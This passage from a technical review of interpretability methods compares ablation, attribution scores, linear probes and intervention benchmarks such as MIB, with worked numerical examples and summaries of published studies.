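Suppose that a core neuron adds 5 to the margin and a counterweight takes away 2 in response. Removing the core neuron removes both effects, so an ablation study would report a drop of 3, while a method that reads the neuron's direct contribution would report 5. Both numbers are correct, because the ablation result also includes everything that reacts to the neuron. This is one possible reason why a probe's list and an ablation disagree about a feature's importance. The law holds for doses between −1 and 1, and the effect levels off beyond −1. Ahmad and colleagues tested the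 law only for this task and the GPT-2 name task.

Their scale also shows that setting a unit to zero doesn't necessarily remove information neutrally. If a neuron has a value of 6 on true statements and 2 on false ones, the midpoint is 4 and one step of λ changes the value by 2. For a true statement, zero corresponds to λ = −2, twice as far from the midpoint as the partner's value. For a false statement, zero corresponds to λ = +2, so the neuron signals "false" more strongly than before. Zeroing this neuron therefore makes every statement look more false than a false statement normally does.

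That may explain why, in Tiwari and colleagues' results, removing the shared latents turned 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. They take the consistent direction as a sign of causal control. But the model had answered "True" on 710 of the statements before the ablation, so 12 percent of its "True" answers changed, compared with 4 percent of its "False" answers. Accuracy fell from 40 to 33 percent. Latents that are active on every statement and favour the answer "True" would produce the same pattern without carrying any information about truth. Replacing each latent's activation with its value on the partner statement, as Ahmad and colleagues do, would distinguish such latents from ones that do carry that information.

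### When the intervention creates its own pathway

Zeroing is one of many edits that produce activations the network never computes by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found this to be common across a wide range of methods. These activations can be harmless if later layers ignore the unnatural part, but they can also activate computations that never run on normal inputs. If those computations produce the expected answer, the network appears to use a feature that it doesn't normally use.

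Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, measured how easily this can happen by planting such routes in four pretrained language models. Each planted unit computes

a = ReLU(u · x − b)

where x is the input to a later layer, u is a fixed direction, and b is slightly above the largest value that u · x reaches on any of the test prompts. The unit is therefore silent on all of those prompts, but it can fire and change the answer when an intervention pushes x too far. By switching the units off, Liu and Chen could tell which of 1.4 million interventions depended on them.

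Measuring how far the edited activation is from natural ones, an obvious safeguard, did not identify the interventions that succeeded through a planted route. On a task about "he" and "she", these interventions were usually closer to natural activations than the ones that succeeded properly, and two standard distance measures did worse than guessing at telling the two groups apart (AUCs of 0.21 to 0.46). Interventions that researchers optimise for success were especially likely to use planted routes. Liu and Chen searched for the direction that best switched the answer on this task. For the three kinds of planted route that push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100 percent of the successes relied mostly on the planted routes.

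The paper's own check instead reruns the edited computation while holding every neuron in the later layers within its range on normal inputs with the same answer, and measures how much of the model's preference disappears. It caught most edits that succeeded through those three kinds of wrong route (AUCs of 0.82 to 1.00). It was unreliable when every neuron stayed in its normal range and only the combination of values was unusual.

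In the unmodified versions of GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions failed the check, so the danger may be rare in practice. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, Liu and Chen searched for a direction that could switch a verb between singular and plural without using the direction that normally does so, and about 30 percent of the successes depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. Optimising a direction until it steers the model therefore shows less than getting the same result by swapping in an activation from a real prompt.

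## Grading attribution methods against a probe

Interventions test most directly whether a network uses a feature, but every test needs new runs of the network. Comparing two finished rankings needs none, so researchers can grade an attribution method cheaply by how well its scores match a probe's list. Done carefully, the procedure has six steps:

1. Fit the probe on one part of the data and list its top features.
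2. Refit it on new samples and for other concepts, to check that the list is stable and distinctive.
3. Decide exactly what the attribution method will explain: the output, the layer, the token and the baseline.
4. Run the method on examples that the probe has not seen, and average its scores into one ranking.
5. Compare this ranking with the probe's list by overlap or rank correlation, next to the value expected by chance.
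6. Ablate the features that appear on only one of the two lists, to find out which list is at fault.

No published study seems to do all of this and report both the stability and the distinctiveness of its reference list.

The choice of measure in step 5 can reverse a result. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) retrained several models with different seeds and compared the SHAP rankings of their 47 input features. A linear model was the most stable by rank correlation over all features, at 0.92, while two tree ensembles averaged 0.76 to 0.79. The tree ensembles were the most stable by overlap of the top five features, with Jaccard values of 0.80 and 0.76. Most of the noise in their rankings came from features with scores near zero, whose order hardly matters. Top-five overlap is coarse, since it can take only six values (0, 0.11, 0.25, 0.43, 0.67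 and 1), so both measures are worth reporting.

The closest published design grades written explanations instead of attribution scores. In *Support-Contra Asymmetry in LLM Explanations*, Patil (2025) had the language model DeepSeek-R1 label film reviews, news articles and encyclopedia entries and explain each label. Patil then trained linear classifiers on the words of the same texts and multiplied each word's value by its weight to find the words that most supported or contradicted the classifier's label. Explanations of correct labels mentioned more of the supporting words and fewer of the contradicting ones than explanations of wrong labels. The design may partly account for this difference, because when the classifier is right and the language model is wrong, the model is explaining a different label and would naturally mention fewer of the words that support the right one.

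Patil also checked the word lists by deleting words from the news articles. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy was 85.4 percent with random words deleted, 84.8 percent with supporting words deleted and 87.7 percent with contradicting words deleted, so the contradicting words affected the model noticeably and the supporting words barely did. Patil describes the classifiers as an external baseline, not as evidence about the model's internal reasoning, because the classifiers don't use its activations.

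### SHAP, probe weights and steering

Xie and Al-Moubayed compared attribution scores with the weights of probes on activations and tested both against interventions. They used the same GPT-2 Small latents and single-sentence film reviews as for their L1 probe. Since integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP give identical scores on a linear probe, they also trained a small non-linear probe with 32 hidden units on the 116 latents that passed their filters. The linear probe was 76 percent accurate and the non-linear one 74 percent.

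On the non-linear probe, the three methods agreed fairly well. The rank correlations were 0.80 between integrated gradients and gradient times input, 0.62 between integrated gradients and SHAP, and 0.42 between SHAP and gradient times input. None had a correlation above 0.04 with the probe's own weights, so all three would have failed if the weights were taken as the correct answer. Each latent has 32 weights in this probe, one for each hidden unit, so Xie and Al-Moubayed used the length of that vector, which has no sign.

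To test which latents affect GPT-2's own output, Xie and Al-Moubayed raised one latent at a time at the last token, in proportion to its usual activation, and recorded how much this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The table shows how well each ranking predicted the size and direction of the change, as rank correlations over the 116 latents.

| Probe | Ranking | Size | Direction |
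|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients, gradient times input | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear | Probe weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Non-linear | SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Non-linear | Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Non-linear | Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |
| Non-linear | Probe weights | −0.01 | no sign |

Grading the attribution methods against a linear probe would have been misleading about the size of changes in the model's output, because the methods would have scored worse for differing from probe weights that predict size less accurately than the methods do. It would have been right about the direction of those changes, which the probe's weights predict and the averaged attribution scores do not.

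The scores probably fail on direction because of how Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged them. On the linear probe, a latent's average score is its weight times the difference between its mean on the 2,000 test sentences and its mean on 100 background sentences. Both groups come from the same collection of reviews, so the difference is mostly sampling noise and the sign of the score is close to random. For example, a latent with a weight of 2 and a mean of 0.50 on the test sentences scores −0.04 if its background mean is 0.52, and +0.04 if another draw of background sentences gives 0.48.

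The noise is larger for latents that vary more, so the size of the average score partly reflects each latent's spread. The steering also changed latents with larger activations more, which may be why SHAP predicts size better than the weights do. Multiplying each weight by the latent's standard deviation would make a fairer reference.

With 116 latents, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.09. The gap of 0.46 on direction is several times its error. The gap on size is 0.16 for the linear probe, which could easily be chance, and 0.29 for the non-linear one, which is more convincing. When Xie and Al-Moubayed repeated the test with ten random draws of 20 latents, none of the 150 results remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But a test on 20 latents can detect only strong correlations, and the averages over the ten draws were similar to the values in the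 table (0.26 for SHAP on size and 0.32 for the linear probe's weights on direction).

Scores for individual sentences keep some information that averaging loses. Among latents active in a given sentence, the sentence's own SHAP scores on the linear probe had a correlation of 0.14 with the direction of ablation effects, compared with −0.31 for the averaged scores. The averaged scores predicted the size of the effects at least as well on the linear probe and clearly better on the non-linear one (0.37 versus 0.08).

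Xie and Al-Moubayed also built sentence pairs in which they knew the cause of the change in sentiment. They either deleted the only emotional word in a sentence or added a clause such as "it was wonderful" to a neutral one. They then tested how well each method distinguished the latents whose activation changed from randomly chosen latents. For additions, SHAP had an AUC of 0.79 and the probe weights had 0.61. For deletions, the AUCs were 0.52 and 0.50, about what guessing would give. GPT-2's preference still moved in the expected direction for 77 percent of deletions, so the deletions did affect the output.

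Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many latents. Another possible reason is that SHAP's score depends on a latent's activation in the edited sentence, where the latents for a deleted word may no longer be active. The weights are at a disadvantage in both tests because they are the same for every sentence. All these results come from one small model, one SAE and one task.

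### Why agreement between methods is not correctness

The three attribution methods agreed with one another much better than they predicted the interventions. In practice, attribution methods often disagree with one another. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues compared six methods and found a median rank correlation below 0.5. They also interviewed data scientists, 84 percent of whom said they met conflicting explanations in their daily work. In an online study, 86 percent of responses showed that people either resolved such conflicts with an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to resolve them.

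Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, proposed comparing six ways of ranking neurons for grammatical and semantic concepts by a vote among the methods, because there was no correct ranking to compare them with. Judging the top neurons by the accuracy of a new classifier had the faults that Antverg and Belinkov described. With 30 neurons, the classifier reached 95 percent for the ranking from an L2-penalised probe, 92 percent for the ranking by mean difference and 81 percent for random neurons. With 100 random neurons, it also reached 92 percent.

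Fan and colleagues therefore scored each method by how well its top neurons matched those of the other methods. One score is a method's average Jaccard overlap with the other methods. The second is its overlap with a single ranking that combines all the methods' rankings and gives more credit to neurons near the top. The table shows the averages for parts of speech in BERT.

| Method | Average overlap with the others | Overlap with the combined ranking |
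|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.269 | 0.532 |
| Elastic-net probe | 0.258 | 0.514 |
| L1 probe | 0.240 | 0.473 |
| L2 probe | 0.177 | 0.362 |
| Overlap of active neuron and concept | 0.156 | 0.365 |
| Gaussian classifier | 0.086 | 0.169 |
| Random | 0.021 | 0.021 |

The mean difference ranked first in most of the layers and models tested. In some settings, it shared 66 percent of its top neurons with the elastic-net probe, even though, unlike the probe, it doesn't train a classifier.

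A vote is good evidence if the methods make independent mistakes. Suppose two methods each list 50 of 768 neurons, both lists contain the same 30 correct ones, and the other 20 entries on each list are random. The lists will share about 0.5 wrong neurons on average (20 × 20 / 738), so nearly every neuron on both lists is correct. But if the same confound leads both methods to add the same 20 wrong neurons, the lists are identical and 40 percent wrong. Three of the six methods in the vote are the same linear classifier with different penalties, so they are likely to share mistakes.

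More importantly, all six methods use only activations and labels, so their vote, like a single probe, can't show whether the network uses the concept. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that a group of similar methods could act as a "lobby" and that a method with an entirely new and correct list would score badly. Their result for the mean difference is more credible because that method had already done better in Antverg and Belinkov's interventions.

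*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) shows that similar designs can greatly inflate agreement between attribution methods. It compared two gradient-based methods for finding important connections in a language model with ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter. The two gradient methods overlapped with each other about ten times as much as with ACDC, although their overlap with ACDC was still 6.6 to 24.5 times a strict chance level. The gap was much smaller when the comparison used whole components of Gemma-3-12B instead of connections. ACDC's overlap with the gradient methods was then 0.28 to 0.31, compared with 0.37 between the two gradient methods.

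### How the probe's training can change the grade

An attribution method's grade may also depend on how the probe was trained. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes on frozen image networks and used attribution methods to show which pixels led to the predicted class. They changed only the probe's loss, using either cross-entropy, where all the classes compete for a total probability of 1, or binary cross-entropy, where the probe makes a separate yes-or-no decision for each class.

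They tested the explanations on grids of four images from different classes and measured what share of the positive attribution for a class fell on that class's image. Attribution spread evenly over the grid would give 25 percent. The table shows the results for layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction's score backwards through the network to the pixels.

| Frozen network | Cross-entropy probe | Binary cross-entropy probe |
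|---|---|---|
| DINO | 52% | 92% |
| MoCov2 | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | 48% | 66% |
| CLIP | 19% | 51% |

Probe accuracy does not show how much the choice of loss affects attribution scores. On three vision transformers, switching from one loss to the other changed accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points but raised one method's localisation score by 4 to 16 points. Gradient times input improved consistently only in networks designed to be more interpretable. Changing the loss can therefore change which attribution method looks best, even though the frozen network is the same.

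The cross-entropy loss depends only on the differences between class scores, so adding the same vector to every class's weights changes no predicted probability. Suppose that a probe on two units has weights (3, 1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "dog". Adding (−3, 4) to both gives (0, 5) and (−3, 5), which changes the top unit for "cat" from the first to the second. Gairola and colleagues built two probes that are equivalent in this way, and the explanations scored 65.7 percent for one and 11.9 percent for the other.

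A probe with a single weight vector for a yes-or-no property doesn't have this problem. For several classes, subtracting the average weight vector from each class's vector removes the ambiguity. Both versions of the example then become (1.5, 0) for "cat" and (−1.5, 0) for "dog". An L2 penalty on the weights has the same effect. Without either step, a multi-class probe's reference list depends partly on its initial weights.

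### What a disagreement can mean

When an attribution method and a probe disagree, the method may be wrong, but there are other possible explanations.

An attribution method and a probe may concern different outputs. A probe predicts a label, while an attribution method usually explains the network's score for its next token. The two lists that Tiwari and colleagues compared for a model told to lie shared about 12 percent of their entries. One list comes from a probe for truth and the other from the model's answer, which also depends on the instruction to lie, so both could be right. Palit and colleagues avoid this mismatch by tracing the features behind the probe's own score. However, they explain the plain difference between the class means and measure accuracy with a noise-corrected version of it, so the accuracy they report is for a somewhat different direction.

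Two models can also reach the same answers in different ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) compared SHAP feature rankings from models that make equivalent predictions. Rankings from six kinds of linear model had average rank correlations of 0.76 to 0.83 with one another but only 0.39 to 0.47 with rankings from tree-based models. A linear probe may therefore weigh features differently from a non-linear network even if it predicts the network's answers perfectly.

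The probe's list may include features that the network doesn't use, and a method is then right to give them a low score. The reference may also be noisy, especially if features are correlated. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) retrained a model for diagnosing breast cancer 50 times. Two measurements of the tumour, its worst perimeter and worst area, have a correlation of 0.98, and their order in the SHAP ranking flipped between models 48 percent of the time, which is close to chance. Published studies had reported the order as stable. If a reference ranks one such feature above the other, the credit a method gets for agreeing is arbitrary.

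Ablation can separate most of these cases. In separate runs, a researcher removes equal numbers of features listed only by the probe, features listed only by the attribution method, and random features as a control, and measures the output that the method explains.

| Removing the probe's extra features | Removing the method's extra features | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | Changes the output | The probe lists unused features |
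| Changes the output | No effect | The method is wrong |
| Changes the output | Changes the output | Both lists are incomplete |
| No effect | No effect | Both lists contain unused features, or other parts of the network compensate |

If the result changes when the researcher refits the probe on new data, the reference is too noisy for any of these conclusions.

### The noise ceiling

Noise in the reference limits the score that even a perfect method can get. Suppose that the probe's score for each feature is the true importance T plus an independent random error, X = T + e. The reliability of X is the share of its variance that comes from T, Var(T) / Var(X). A perfect method would return T itself, and its correlation with the reference would be

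corr(X, T) = Var(T) / √(Var(X) Var(T)) = √reliability

A reference with a reliability of 0.64 therefore caps a perfect method's correlation at 0.8. If the method's scores are noisy too, the classical attenuation formula gives

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the reference × reliability of the method)

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.64 and 0.81, the highest correlation we can expect between them is √(0.64 × 0.81) = 0.72. An observed correlation of 0.54 would then correspond to a true correlation of 0.54 / 0.72 = 0.75.

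To estimate the reliability of a probe's scores, a researcher fits the probe separately on two halves of the data and computes the correlation r between the two sets of scores. Because each fit uses only half the data, the researcher then corrects r with the Spearman–Brown formula, 2r / (1 + r). For example, an r of 0.47 gives a reliability of 0.94 / 1.47, or 0.64. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) applies this method to people's judgements of whether images look authentic. It estimates the reliability of the networks' predictions from ten independently trained versions of each network and combines the two reliabilities into a joint ceiling. The ceiling is calculated from the reliability itself, and using its square root by mistake would raise the ceiling in the first example from 0.8 to 0.89.

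The ceiling can also rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) found that irrelevant context changes different language models' answers on almost unrelated sets of questions. On one benchmark, noise would shrink a correlation by a factor of 0.75 at worst, so a true correlation of 0.30 would still measure at least 0.22. The near-zero correlations between models therefore reflected a real difference. Similarly, even if the weights of Xie and Al-Moubayed's non-linear probe had a reliability of only 0.25, a perfect attribution method would reach a correlation of 0.5, far above the 0.04 they observed.

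The formula treats errors as random, but a suppressor that appears in every resample counts as reliable, so the calculated ceiling can be too high. If the probe and the attribution method use the same examples, their errors may be related, and the observed correlation can exceed the ceiling. Top-k lists have no equally simple formula, but the overlap between two probe lists from separate data is a practical substitute. If these lists share 25 of 50 entries, a method that shares 25 entries with either list agrees with the reference as well as a repeat of the probe does.

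Each attribution method needs its own reliability estimate. Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, measured how much the highlighted areas of chest X-ray heatmaps overlapped between an early and a late stage of training, in three networks with AUCs above 0.99. InceptionV3 was the most stable network with LayerCAM (0.777, against 0.699 for DenseNet201), but DenseNet201 was the most stable with Grad-CAM++ (0.690, against 0.643 for InceptionV3). Real changes in the networks, as well as noise, can lower these overlaps, so they would understate a method's reliability on a fixed network.

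### Grading by intervention instead

Grading methods by their effects on the network does not require a reference list. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) does this with two tests on language models of up to 8 billion parameters.

The first test covers methods that score the connections between a model's parts. The benchmark keeps the highest-scoring connections as a circuit C and replaces the signals in the others with those from a counterfactual prompt, one that usually has a different answer. It then computes how much of the model's preference between the two answers remains:

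f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m measures the preference, N is the whole model and ∅ is the model with every connection replaced. A value of 1 means the circuit behaves like the full model. The benchmark computes this value for ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the connections to all of them, and averages the distance from 1, so the best score is 0.

Random circuits scored between 0.68 and 0.75. A method that estimates each connection's effect with integrated gradients did best overall, scoring between 0.00 and 0.22. A method that only measures how similar the signals at the two ends of a connection are, with no interventions or gradients, scored between 0.18 and 0.84. The benchmark can therefore distinguish good attribution methods from bad ones without a probe.

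Measuring the exact effect of every connection separately did not always score best. It scored 0.02 on the name task in GPT-2 Small but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few examples, because the measurement is slow, and that single effects may not predict the effect of changing many connections together. A list of single-feature ablation effects is therefore an imperfect reference too. The test also favours methods that use the same kind of counterfactual replacement as the benchmark, much as a classifier favours the neurons that a probe picked.

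The second test measures whether a method can find where a model stores a particular variable, such as whether to carry a one when adding. To check a proposed location, the benchmark runs the model on 17 + 25 but inserts, at that location, the signal from 30 + 47, where nothing carries. If the location is right, the answer should change from 42 to 32.

A method that learns directions from such swaps did best on most tasks. On multiple-choice questions in Gemma-2 2B, it found the position of the correct answer with 79 percent accuracy on average across layers, compared with 56 percent for selected neurons and 48 percent for SAE latents. Part of its lead comes from training on the same measure the benchmark grades on, though with separate examples. On addition in Gemma, every method scored at chance. This could mean that the methods missed the variable or that the model doesn't add in this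 way, so a low score can be as ambiguous as a disagreement with a probe.

The benchmark also needs tasks that the model can do, paired prompts with known effects, and a hypothesis about the variables involved. Without that hypothesis, researchers can still use interventions to compare methods on a large scale. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) applied the same three interventions to groups of neurons from eight scoring methods, using a million prompts. Its control shuffles neurons between groups but keeps each group's size and layers.

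A probe is useful when interventions take too much compute or have no clear output to measure. Ablating 16,384 latents one at a time on 1,000 prompts takes about 16 million runs of the layers above. Using a probe to narrow the latents to 100 first reduces this to 100,000. Gradients also take little compute, since one backward pass per prompt estimates the effect of every latent, but they need an output to explain. A probe needs only labels, so it can suggest features for a property such as whether a conversation has high stakes, which may not correspond to any single next token.

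The shortlist can omit features that the network uses, so a researcher should also ablate a random sample of latents from outside it. If none of 300 sampled latents has an effect, one can be 95 percent confident that at most about 1 percent of the latents outside the shortlist do. In a dictionary of 16,384 latents, the shortlist could still be missing more than 160 features.
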